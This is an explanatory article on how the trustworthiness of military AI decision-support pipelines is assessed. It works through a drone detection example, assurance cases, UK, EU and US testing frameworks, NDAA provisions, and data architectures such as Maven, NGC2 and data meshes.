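# Trusted algorithms and data architectures for military AI: how battlefield data pipelines are assured before use

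## What a battlefield data pipeline is and what "trusted" means

A battlefield data pipeline is the chain of steps that carries data from a sensor or database, through processing and AI models, to a person who must make a decision. Armed forces build these pipelines because no commander can watch every camera feed and read every intelligence report. The software at the end of the chain is often called a decision-support system. One example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the US military uses for targeting and other tasks. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* lists among the inputs to such systems sensors in space, in the air, on the ground and at sea, along with signals and human intelligence. Militaries also tend to add commercial and open-source information because the systems generally work better with more data, but each added source is another way for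 bad data to get in. Each pipeline relies on a data architecture, the design that sets where data are stored, in what formats, how they move, and who may read or change them.

### One vehicle, from camera to screen

Suppose a small reconnaissance drone is flying over a road near a front line. At 09:14 its camera picks up a vehicle parked outside a walled compound. A detection model on board labels the vehicle "rocket launcher" with a confidence score of 0.87. The drone sends a headquarters a short report containing the label and its metadata, or data about data, which here are the score, time and position. Software there combines the report with one from a ground radar, which picked up a vehicle-sized object moving along the same road two minutes earlier. This is called sensor fusion, and it produces a track, a running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. The software also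 looks up the compound in a database, where an entry last checked fourteen months ago lists it as an enemy vehicle depot. The commander's screen shows all of this as a single red symbol labeled "hostile launcher".

Every stage can fail, and in its own way.

| Stage | One way it can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The camera records the scene | Jamming throws off the drone's satellite navigation, and the vehicle appears outside the wrong compound |
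| The model labels the vehicle | From above, a flatbed lorry carrying drainpipes looks like a launcher |
| The radio link carries the report | The link drops the time of observation, and the receiving software fills in the time of arrival |
| Fusion software merges the reports | The radar picked up a different vehicle, and two objects become one track |
| The database supplies context | The enemy left months ago and a relief agency moved in |
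| The screen presents the result | The display shows the symbol but not the 0.87 or the age of the database entry |

Only one of these six is a failure of the AI model. Testing the model alone, however thoroughly, would miss the other five, and the red symbol looks the same whichever of the six has happened.

### What the model's numbers mean

The label and the score come from a model trained by supervised learning. Its developer collected training data, which were aerial photographs in which people had already marked the launchers, lorries and cars, then ran a procedure that adjusted the model's internal numbers until its labels largely matched the human ones. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of these numbers, and unlike the coefficients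 of an ordinary regression, they generally have no plain interpretation. Testers therefore can't tell from the numbers why the model labels a lorry full of pipes as a launcher, and have to investigate by showing it pictures.

Strictly speaking, the training procedure is the algorithm and its product is the model. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, makes this distinction and warns that running the same procedure several times on the same data may yield different models. People who talk about a "trusted algorithm" nearly always mean a trained model. The distinction matters when a model is retrained, because earlier test results may not apply to the new model.

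A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that the model attaches to each label. A score of 0.87 on the label "launcher" can be read as an 87 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher only if somebody has tested the model on vehicles of known type and found that labels with scores around 0.87 are right about 87 per cent of the time. Even then, the reading holds only in conditions like those of the test. The software often applies a cut-off, passing on labels that score above, say, 0.8 and dropping the rest.

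Precision is the share of the model's "launcher" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of real launchers that the model finds. Suppose testers show the model 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers, and it labels 120 as launchers, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 90 out of 120, or 75 per cent, and its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 96 per cent. Accuracy is much less useful here, because a model that never reported a launcher would still reach 90 per cent.

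Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. The guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a chemical-attack detector whose developers reward it mainly for catching attacks. Training then increases false alarms, possibly until troops cannot use the detector. The right balance depends on how the output will be used. A commander routing a convoy around launchers can accept false alarms that would be intolerable when choosing targets.

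Precision also depends on where the model is used. If the same detector is moved, unchanged, to a road where launchers make up one vehicle in a hundred instead of one in ten, its precision drops from 75 per cent to about 21 per cent. Among 10,000 vehicles, it still finds 90 of the 100 launchers, but at the same error rate it also mislabels 330 of the 9,900 other vehicles as launchers.

Drift is change over time in the data a model receives, so that they no longer resemble the data it was trained or tested on. For example, snow falls, crews start draping nets over their launchers, or grit scratches the lens. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, counts both degraded sensors and changed inputs as sources of drift. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled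 Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, treats it as certain that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data. Precision figures therefore need to be reported with the place and date of the test data.

### Intact, accurate, current

People also call the records in a pipeline, such as the entry for the compound, "trusted". The word can cover three properties. Data are intact if nothing but permitted processing has altered them since their source recorded them. They are accurate if they matched the world at the time they describe. They are current if they still match it closely enough for the decision at hand.

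The fourteen-month-old entry may be intact and may have been accurate when an analyst typed it. If the enemy has since moved out, it is no longer current, and a check for tampering would not detect that. The launcher label is seconds old and may also have arrived intact, but it is wrong if the vehicle is a lorry. The report that lost its time of observation is no longer intact, though its label and position may be correct.

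Each property needs its own kind of evidence. A digital signature, a cryptographic check on whether a message has changed since its sender signed it, is evidence only that the data is intact. Checking accuracy requires comparison with an independent source, and checking currency requires a date and someone to go back and see whether the data still holds. Provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, makes all of these checks easier but doesn't replace any of them. In data poisoning, an adversary deliberately corrupts the data that a model trains on or draws upon, and if this happens before the data is signed, the corrupted data will pass the signature check.

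### Why users' confidence is not evidence

*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a primer for military testers, distinguishes trust, a state of mind in the person who relies on something, from trustworthiness, a property of the thing relied on. In everyday speech, "trust" can mean either. The primer also reports that the academic literature contains more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology.

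The most practical definition of trustworthiness comes from Tate (2021), *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. Tate considers a system trustworthy to the extent that, when used correctly, it dependably does its job well and does nothing undesirable, and that the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that suddenly requires decisive action from a driver after hours of boredom. Such a car could function as designed and still not be trustworthy. A command display that hides the age of its database entries has the same defect, even if the detector behind it is good.

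Justified confidence is confidence based on evidence of trustworthiness. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) argues that developers' confidence is not enough without evaluation data from varied conditions, including edge cases. Users' confidence is not enough either. Even soldiers who have worked with a system for months are often not the best judges of it, because they seldom learn whether its outputs were correct. For example, a commander who sees a red symbol outside a compound and reroutes a convoy never learns whether the symbol was correct.

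Confidence can also rise for reasons unrelated to performance. *Developing AI Trust* cites research in which signalling transparency raised users' trust whether or not the system was transparent, and other work in which inaccurate explanations led people to rely on a system too much. Razin and Alexander point out that vendors have an interest in maximising trust, but testers should want calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on a system as much as its trustworthiness warrants and no more. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), on how researchers measure trust and reliance, likewise warns that perceived trust can be an inaccurate measure because users may misjudge how trustworthy a system is.

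Users' attitudes are evidence only of whether they will use the system correctly. Operators who ignore a good detector or obey a bad one make the whole arrangement work worse. The U.S. Department of Defense's manual therefore tells testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The results describe the people and the machine together, so they cannot replace the precision figure.

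Asking which of two systems is "more trustworthy" overall also does not help much. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) uses Malle and Ullman's distinction between performance trust (is it reliable and capable?) and moral trust (is it sincere and ethical?). People tend to apply mainly performance trust to machines. The paper argues that a single scale of trustworthiness is unsuitable for an opaque targeting system, because the same system can score high on some aspects and low on others.

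### Assurance, and who has to be convinced

Assurance is the work of using evidence to justify confidence that a system does what its users need and that its risks are acceptable. Some writers use the word for the product of that work. Kapusta and colleagues use it to mean the grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes it as a compelling case for the trustworthiness of a system or algorithm. Assurance is usually written up as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a top claim about the system to sub-claims and the evidence for each.

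Much of that evidence comes from verification and validation. Verification checks that people built a thing to its specification, and validation checks that it serves its real use. The U.S. Department of Defense's guidebook applies both to data as well as to models. Suppose the developer's photographs are correctly labelled, properly formatted and free of poisoning, and there are plenty of them. They pass verification. If they all show desert roads in summer and the drone is going to a forest in winter, they fail validation, because they do not cover the mission. Likewise a model passes verification if it does its task reasonably well on test images that nobody used in training, and validation only if that performance is adequate for the intended environment and manner of use. (Machine-learning developers also say "validation data" for the images they use to tune a model's settings. It is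 an unlucky overlap, and the two senses have little to do with each other.)

Several people with different needs are involved. The developer trains the detector and knows most about it, but also wants it to pass. A data owner maintains a sensor feed or database; for the compound, that might be an intelligence cell the developer has never met. The tester gathers evidence independently. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's manual, test organisations hold back an independent test dataset that shares no items with the developer's data and is hidden from the developer.

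A named official then decides whether the evidence is good enough to accept the system's remaining risk and allow its use. This formal decision is called authorisation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates it from testing, which generates data, and from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. The decision to field a system also weighs operational need, cost and schedule, and typically belongs to someone outside the test organisation. Finally, the commander has to act on the symbol. The National Academies observe that confidence means something different at each level: testers set conditions for release, while users care less about tests in controlled settings than about whether the system works in the field and what happens if it degrades or fails.

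### Two readings of "trusted algorithm"

"Trusted" has no single agreed definition. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI and society, found that some papers base trustworthiness on transparency and others on reliability and technical robustness. The U.S. Department of Defense (2025) has proposed a trustworthiness metric for its test teams, with its own definition. In *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, Warner and Romansky (2026) consider the lack of common definitions, together with unreliable data, a bigger obstacle to governing military AI than advanced weapons.

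Disagreement over what "trusted" means in military use is mostly between a technical and a procedural reading. On the technical reading, an algorithm is trusted if someone has measured its performance in a stated use and found it sufficient, for example its precision and recall on particular vehicles in particular terrain. On the procedural reading, it is trusted if it has gone through a set process and the right official has approved it. The guidebook calls one such step accreditation and describes it as an approval process, in contrast to verification and validation, which are evaluation.

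The procedural reading has considerable merit, because a commander cannot study test reports at 09:14 and an approval at least identifies who accepted the risk. Measurement alone also cannot determine whether 75 per cent precision is enough. But a system can be approved without enough evidence. Richard and colleagues warn that test results may satisfy every process requirement without supporting the inference that a system will behave in the field as it did in testing. They discuss agentic AI, systems that pursue goals over many steps and choose their own tools, and exclude narrow detectors like the drone's. The same problem can still arise for a detector if the approved version is used somewhere it was not tested.

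It is therefore more useful to define a trusted algorithm as one with recorded evidence that it performs as needed in a stated use. The drone's detector could meet that standard for finding launchers on open roads in summer but not on the same roads in January.

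## Stating what must be shown before use

Evidence can only support trust in a system for a stated use, so a programme team has to state the use first. The claim "The drone finds launchers" is too vague because it doesn't specify where, in what season, how reliably or for which decision, and almost any test result would seem to support it. To make it testable, the team writes down the use and its limits, rates the harm that errors would do, and drafts one top claim about the system. The team then splits that claim into sub-claims and decides what evidence would support each one and who has to supply it.

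### The use, its limits and the harm of an error

The UK Ministry of Defence directive *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which all ministry staff must apply, requires project teams to define a system's operational design domain, the conditions that its designers built it to handle. Teams must also tell operators and risk owners what those conditions are, and keep the system within bounds of place, time or function. The drone's detector, for example, might be limited to open roads in one brigade's sector, to daylight between May and September, and to helping planners route convoys around launchers. Use in snow and target selection would then be out of scope until somebody gathers evidence for them.

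Kapusta and colleagues follow the Pentagon's safety standard in treating risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability. In convoy routing, a false alarm causes a detour, while a missed launcher can put the convoy in range, so the team should rate misses as the greater risk. In targeting, a false label could lead to a strike on a relief agency's vehicles. The same model therefore needs a separate risk rating and set of claims for each use.

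In Britain the risk rating also determines who must approve the project. Staff score impact and likelihood on the assumption that the planned controls are working, then refer the remaining risk to the matching level of approval, which for some projects means ministers. Ministry policy calls for special attention to uses of AI in applying force. If the risk is major or worse, the team must also record why it chose AI over an existing technology.

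A claim also needs a threshold. The UK Ministry of Defence lets teams argue that an AI component carries no more risk than the software or people it replaces, which at least gives them a baseline to measure against. Suppose analysts watching the drone's video used to spot 85 per cent of launchers. The detector must then do better than 85 per cent, and the test must include enough launchers to show that it does. A detector with a true recall of exactly 85 per cent would still find 90 or more of 100 launchers about one time in ten, by luck. With 200 launchers, its chance of finding 180 or more falls to about three in a hundred.

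### One assurance case for the drone report

Kapusta and colleagues use their definition of assurance as the top claim for every system, and the drone team has to make it specific. The team could claim that on open roads in the brigade's sector, in daylight from May to September, planners who use the pipeline are no more likely to send a convoy past a launcher than planners who rely on analysts watching the video. This claim is about the planners' decisions, so the team can't establish it just by showing that the detector works well.

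The thresholds below are illustrative, and a real team would have to defend each one.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Who supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data: the photographs cover the vehicles, roads and light in the stated use, and every database entry on the screen shows when somebody last checked it | Counts of photographs by vehicle, terrain and month; a list of check dates | The developer for the photographs, the intelligence cell for the database |
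| Model: the detector finds more than 85 per cent of launchers, and at least 60 per cent of its launcher labels are right where one vehicle in ten is a launcher | A test on 200 or more launchers that the developer has never seen | The independent tester |
| Integration: time, position and score reach headquarters unchanged, and the fusion software wrongly joins two vehicles in no more than one merger in 50 | Replays of recorded flights past known vehicles, some with the radio link interrupted | The integrator, the firm that connects the parts |
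| Security: an unauthorised change to a report, a database entry or the model raises an alarm, and so does jamming of the drone's navigation | Attacks staged by a team that did not build the system | The security team |
| Human use: planners notice old entries and low scores, and choose safe routes even when the symbol is wrong | An exercise with planted errors | The brigade, with human-factors specialists |

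Specialists already produce much of this evidence, but usually in separate offices with separate vocabularies. Kapusta and colleagues warn that a system can pass all of their reviews and still have a weakness that falls between them. Security testers may probe the network without asking whether an altered image would fool the model, while a safety board may check the machinery without considering hostile inputs. Suppose a launcher crew lays planks and a tarpaulin over the vehicle until it looks like a flatbed lorry from above. Nobody has broken into anything, the tester's photographs contain no such disguise, and the integrator sees every message arrive intact. With the sub-claims side by side, a reviewer can at least ask which of them covers disguise, and none in the table above does.

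### When a piece of evidence is missing

The argument needs all five sub-claims to hold at once, so one incomplete row weakens the whole case even when the other four are complete. If the intelligence cell never sends the check dates for its database, an assessor might be 95 per cent confident in each of the other four sub-claims but only 50 per cent confident in the data sub-claim. Confidence that all five hold then cannot exceed 50 per cent, however good the model is, and is about 41 per cent if the doubts are independent. Even with 95 per cent for every row, the figure is only about 77 per cent on the same assumption. These percentages are judgements, not measurements, but they show that more work on the strongest row is a poor use of time.

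How much a missing date matters depends on how the data is used. For routing, a stale depot entry mostly sends convoys on needless detours, so a commander might reasonably accept it for a few weeks. For targeting, the claim fails without the date, because nobody can say who is in the compound.

The team can try to obtain the dates. It can also remove database entries from the planners' screen and narrow the data sub-claim to the photographs, so that the evidence supports it. It should not write "to follow" in the evidence column and leave the top claim unchanged.

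### Three procedures, and what each asks about data

The framework from Kapusta and colleagues has three phases. To prepare, a team starts an assurance plan, describes the need and the system (including foreseeable misuse), identifies the AI components, and defines its claims. It also decides what evidence and reviewers it will need, and how it will keep the assurance case valid once the system is in service. To establish assurance, the team plans and runs an assessment, analyses the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked, repeating these steps until the reviewers accept the case. To maintain assurance, it monitors the fielded system, controls versions, handles incidents, and reassesses at set intervals and after major changes.

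The framework covers data only briefly. Teams document what data the AI components use, can offer the provenance of training data as evidence, and monitor for drift after fielding. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave thresholds, methods and roles to each organisation. The drone team would learn that it needs a claim about its photographs, but not how many photographs are enough.

The UK Ministry of Defence is far more specific. Its teams take legal advice and assess ethical risk at the outset, then plan, set requirements, analyse hazards (including failures in the data), design, train, verify, integrate and monitor. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for AI, and its board submits a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. Training data must be relevant to the intended conditions, complete across the likely inputs, balanced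 and accurate. Balance may mean over-representing rare things, so a team might include more launchers than would appear on a real road. Accuracy also covers the sensor, so photographs from a different camera may not qualify. Developers keep training data apart from the data they use to test progress, and a separate team verifies the model on a third set, similar to the held-back test set in the Pentagon's operational-testing manual. Teams must also record the data's provenance from collection until the AI takes it in.

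These rules concern data for machine learning, and none of the four properties is about whether the data are up to date. The fourteen-month-old compound entry falls under a broader rule that puts all data influencing the AI's output under configuration management, the controlled tracking of versions and changes. This would show who last edited the entry but would not require anyone to check the compound itself.

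The ten-step process in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) follows a system as it matures, from level 0, an idea, to level 9, monitoring in service. A working group published it in an annex of example frameworks, and each level ends with a review. The demands on data grow along the way:

- Level 0 needs no data, and level 1 needs only a small representative sample, which may be synthetic.
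- At levels 2 and 3, teams can use public benchmarks or simulated data, and they set some aside as standard tests.
- From level 4 the data must be real and representative, and must arrive through a trial pipeline that resembles the final one.
- Level 5 deals with unclear responsibility for data, and at level 6 teams collect negative examples to expose errors.
- At level 7 the team fixes a "golden" dataset for checking every new version. It also tests for data errors at several points in the pipeline, rather than inferring data quality from the model's scores.
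- By level 8 the system logs its incoming data automatically, and at level 9 staff watch those logs for drift.

Level 7 matters most for the drone because its check on the data could catch the report that lost its time of observation, which no score on photographs would reveal. After deployment, any change to a component sends the system back to level 7 or earlier. The process is weaker on responsibility, because the annex does not specify who decides whether to deploy at the end of level 8, or how much risk is too much.

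The three can be used together despite their different formats. A drone team could take its schedule from the European levels and its data rules from the British directive, then use the American framework to link the results to a claim.

### What US law requires

Congress has written some of this into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets US defence policy. Three of its sections have applied since 18 December 2025. Under the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads a cross-department team that must produce a standard framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures, documentation rules and security requirements. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) calls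 for a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity, covering model tampering and data leakage among other threats. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for AI suppliers. The framework must address data poisoning, and the department must include it in its contracting rules.

| Due | What the Pentagon owes | Section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June 2026 | The assessment team in place | 1533 |
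| 16 June 2026 | The AI cybersecurity policy | 1512 |
| 16 June 2026 | A progress report on the supplier framework, which has no deadline of its own | 1513 |
| 31 August 2026 | A report on how well current AI security practices work | 1512 |
| 1 January 2027 | Lead organisations named for AI applications | 1533 |
| 1 June 2027 | The standard assessment framework | 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessments of all major AI systems | 1533 |

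A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. A launcher detector that serves forty planners falls outside the definition, though the same detector inside a department-wide platform might not. The statute also concentrates on models. Its list of what the assessment framework must contain omits data quality, and the other two sections deal mainly with protecting data from theft or tampering. The assessment team may add elements, so it could still ask about stale databases, but Congress does not require it to. Section 1532 limits the choice of model before testing starts by barring the department from using AI from DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea unless the Secretary grants a waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

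The first four deadlines had passed by early December 2026. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Pentagon met them, because the law requires briefings and reports to congressional committees but does not require their publication. A related instruction, in force since 8 September, is public. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, it requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified and to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. Such records would be useful evidence in an assurance case, but the instruction covers how programmers build software and is much narrower than the policy that section 1512 requires.

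The later deadlines may not be met. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors, counts 378 AI uses across the department and describes staffing problems in the office that leads the assessment team. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that only three of the ten posts for overseeing responsible AI were filled in February. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

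The fiscal 2027 act is not yet law. The House subcommittee text from May, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, reuses the numbers 1512 and 1513 for different provisions. Its section 1513 would extend rules on testing, auditability and rapid revalidation to AI that merely recommends or influences decisions about using force, which could cover many decision-support screens. A Senate draft would create a repository of system failures and near misses and require systems to keep records of target-selection data, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's operational test office would have to confirm that systems work against adversaries who adapt, while the Pentagon's own budget request cuts that office by two-thirds. The House passed its bill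 in July, as The New Arab's *What is Section 219, the new US-Israel defence cooperation bill?* noted, but the two chambers were still negotiating in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*, so any of these provisions could still drop out.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

An assurance case starts from the claim that the system is good enough, and the people who write it usually want that to be true. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that this invites confirmation bias, because engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will find reasons to think so. She argues that engineers find hazards when they look for ways the system could kill people.

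The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. The aircraft type had a safety case, the forerunner of the assurance case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who compiled it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. They had left many hazards unresolved and missed the most important ones.

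This criticism partly applies to the framework from Kapusta and colleagues. Its top claim is affirmative from the start, teams repeat the second phase until reviewers accept the case, and no step covers abandoning a system. The UK Ministry of Defence, by contrast, forbids teams to adopt an AI component when the uncertainties of assuring it are too great.

Defenders of assurance cases usually answer with independent review. The British directive calls for a separate team to verify the model, and recommends an independent ethics check for large or ethically risky projects. Kapusta and colleagues ask for review by appropriate stakeholders and leave each organisation to choose them. Formal independence is not enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised that firm too. A reviewer needs access to the raw evidence and enough standing to refuse approval, and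 both are hard to secure when a commander wants the system soon.

The other answer is to make the search for contrary evidence part of the case, which seems methodologically stronger to me.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who work on assurance, call such evidence "defeaters" and want authors to record each one and how they dealt with it. The European process has a similar requirement at level 5, where teams must analyse the risks of the scenarios they did not test.

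For the drone, the list of possible defeaters might include dusk, planks and tarpaulins, a jammed navigation signal, and lorries loaded with pipes. Suppose the tester photographs 40 lorries loaded with pipes and the detector labels 15 of them as launchers. The precision figure from the general test no longer holds on any road that leads to a building site. The team can retrain the detector or exclude those roads, but should record the result in the assurance case either way. The tester should write the list before seeing the developer's evidence, because the developer has the least reason to think of problems like the pipe lorries.

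## Choosing the data architecture

In its assurance case, the drone team claims that time, position and score reach headquarters unchanged. The data architecture largely determines whether the team can support that claim, because the drone, the radar and the compound database come from different suppliers and store their data in different forms. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral thesis that draws on six studies, concludes that the availability and quality of data, and the infrastructure for handling them, limit military AI more than algorithms do.

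An architecture for this pipeline has to take in data from different kinds of sources, translate it into shared terms, make it findable, control who may read or change it, and keep working when links fail. The *Data Mesh Reference Architecture (DMRA)* (2024), a blueprint from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), splits similar work into fifteen services, including a catalogue of data held across the department and a controlled vocabulary. It illustrates the vocabulary with an exercise in which aircrew report "flying blue forces", meaning friendly aircraft, while a ship reports a "blue-water vessel", meaning a civilian sailboat on the open ocean. Software that matched on the word "blue" could record the sailboat as part of the friendly force.

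Some of these jobs conflict. Access control works best when software checks every request against an up-to-date list of permissions, but a unit that has lost its link can't reach the list. It must either go without the data or rely on a saved copy of the permissions, which may still admit someone whose access headquarters has since withdrawn.

### The drone's report in the four layers of NGC2

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the US Army's programme to put battlefield data and applications on one shared platform, divides the work into four layers. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes what the Army intends each layer to do, and the drone's report would pass through them in this order:

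- The transport layer moves information between users by radio and satellite. It carries the label, score, time and position to the brigade's command post.
- The infrastructure layer supplies storage and computing, with or without a connection to the cloud. A computer in a command vehicle receives the report and keeps it.
- The data layer gives all applications a common source of data. Software here converts the report into the shared form and sets it beside the radar's report and the compound's database entry.
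- The application layer holds the tools that people use, including the map. Here the planners see the red symbol.

A different Army programme manager is responsible for each layer, so an assessor knows whom to ask about each one, but faults between layers can be missed. If a report loses its time of observation, the radio staff can show that every byte arrived, the data staff can show that they stored what they received, and the application staff can show that the map matches the stored data. Somebody has to be responsible for following individual reports through every layer, from bottom to top.

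The Army's fiscal 2026 budget request gave the data layer $140 million of NGC2's $3.3 billion, or about 4 per cent, compared with $1.7 billion for transport and $1.2 billion for infrastructure. Most of the money therefore buys equipment that cannot correct a wrong label. The split doesn't measure how much the Army cares about data, because radios and computers cost more than software.

Until this summer the Army was trying out two data layers. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that a team led by Anduril built one from scratch for the 4th Infantry Division, while Lockheed Martin's team built the other for the 25th on top of an earlier network upgrade. In June the Army chose a common layer, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Anduril leads the work, using its own Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry, and a third company, Raft, provides registries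 and conversion tools. With a single layer, the Army doesn't have to maintain converters between divisions. However, test results from the 25th's old layer are now less relevant, because that division is switching to software that behaves differently. GAO found that an Army evaluation of an exercise in early 2026 left data translation and the data layer's behaviour over poor links for later tests.

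### Maven: many sources on one map

The Maven Smart System is a software platform with no radios or vehicles of its own. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and its main purpose is to put many kinds of data on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US Central Command's installation drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and that industry sources say the number has grown a lot since. Many military sensors use custom formats, and before Maven, analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, has said his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing them.

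One reason to use a common form is that it needs far fewer converters. Among 179 sources there are 15,931 possible pairs, and nobody could write and maintain a converter for each. If every source converts to one shared model, 179 converters are enough, though each can still fail. If each converter has a 99.9 per cent chance of working correctly on a given day, and failures are independent, all 179 work on about 84 per cent of days. On roughly one day in six, at least one source is feeding the map incorrectly. A mistake in the shared model is worse because it affects every source at once.

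Maven also connects the data to weapons. AI models mark possible targets in video with a yellow box. In the same interface, a user can select a target, compare aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, has said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those transfers were slow and must have introduced errors, but they also meant that a person saw the data at each step.

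The published evidence is about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. CSIS thinks the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no figure for how often the data on the map were wrong.

### Central store, fabric or mesh

The designer of a pipeline must also choose where to store the data and who will manage it. The oldest option is a central store, either a warehouse, where software fits data to a set structure before it is stored, or a lake, which holds raw data to be structured when someone needs it. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Andreas Hellander, whose company Scaleout sells software for distributed military AI, acknowledges that centralisation offers a consistent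 picture and a clear place to enforce security and approve models. An assessor could examine one set of access rules and, in a lake, go back to the drone's original message.

The U.S. Army has argued against relying on one huge central data lake, which can quickly become a "data swamp", according to its *Innovation Exchange Lab opens virtual doors to enable more rapid Army modernization*. If a brigade loses its link to the central store, it has only the data it copied beforehand, and a single missile could destroy the store for everyone.

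A data fabric leaves data in their existing stores and puts one access layer over them. The layer keeps metadata about what each store holds, and a user can search all the stores as if they were one. The planners could see the compound's entry through a fabric without the intelligence cell having to move its database, and the access layer is a natural place to log who read what. *Data Architectures and their Technical Requirements (DATER)* (Hoseini, Quix and Decker, 2026) uses the term in this sense. Others use it more loosely. *Logistics for Data* (Hawkins and Orechovesky, 2023), written by two engineers on the Army's data architecture staff, uses it for a common database that all applications share.

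Fabrics are harder to assure in other ways. A query's answer depends on the state of several stores when it runs, so a test that passed on Monday may fail on Thursday because one owner has changed a column. Hoseini and colleagues list AI-managed metadata as a requirement for a fabric, so the team would have to test the model that tags the records as well as the one that spots launchers. There is also no agreed reference design to test against.

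Hawkins and Orechovesky warn that systems on a poor network may not be able to reach the shared data. A partial failure could be more dangerous than a total one. If the layer reaches the drone's detections but not the intelligence cell's database, the map may show a compound with no entry, and a planner could easily take that to mean nothing is known about it. The software has to mark a store as unreachable instead of leaving a blank.

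A data mesh is mainly a way of dividing responsibility. Zhamak Dehghani, who introduced the idea in 2019, proposed that the teams who produce data should own it and publish it as products for others to use, under common rules and on a shared technical platform. In a mesh, the intelligence cell would publish its list of compounds with the date of each check, the drone unit would publish its detections, and a central catalogue would list both. This helps with the gap in the drone team's assurance case, because the team would know whom to ask about a missing check date.

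The difficulty with a data mesh is that each owner must be assessed separately. Hoseini and colleagues report that providers often see no benefit in the extra work of publishing data, although the fashion retailer Zalando did move to a mesh after its central lake suffered from poor quality and unclear ownership. *What Went Wrong with Data Lakes?* (2026) cites a second-hand summary of Gartner research in which only 18 per cent of organisations had the governance a mesh needs, and argues that organisations that couldn't govern one lake are unlikely to manage many separate domains. This evidence is mostly about companies. An army can order its units to publish data, but it can't expect an intelligence cell packing up under shellfire to keep its list current.

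A data mesh does not specify how or where owners store their data, as Hawkins and Orechovesky point out, so adopting one does not guarantee access when the link fails. If all the data products sit in the same cloud, a brigade that loses its link is cut off from them just as it would be from a central store, though its catalogue still lists them.

Armed forces combine the designs. An Army panel described a mesh as a layer on top of data fabrics (U.S. Army, *Demystifying data across the force*). Under the Army's data strategy, as INFORMS (2026) describes it, owners produce their own data and a central hub handles the catalogue, interfaces and identity checks. Full decentralisation may be rare anywhere. *Beyond the Data Mesh Illusion* (2026) reports that supposedly decentralised pilots often still depend on a central team for common models and security review. The Army also calls NGC2's new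 data layer a data mesh, though one company leads it. An assessor should therefore ignore the label and ask who owns each dataset, who can change the shared rules, and which copies remain available if a link is cut.

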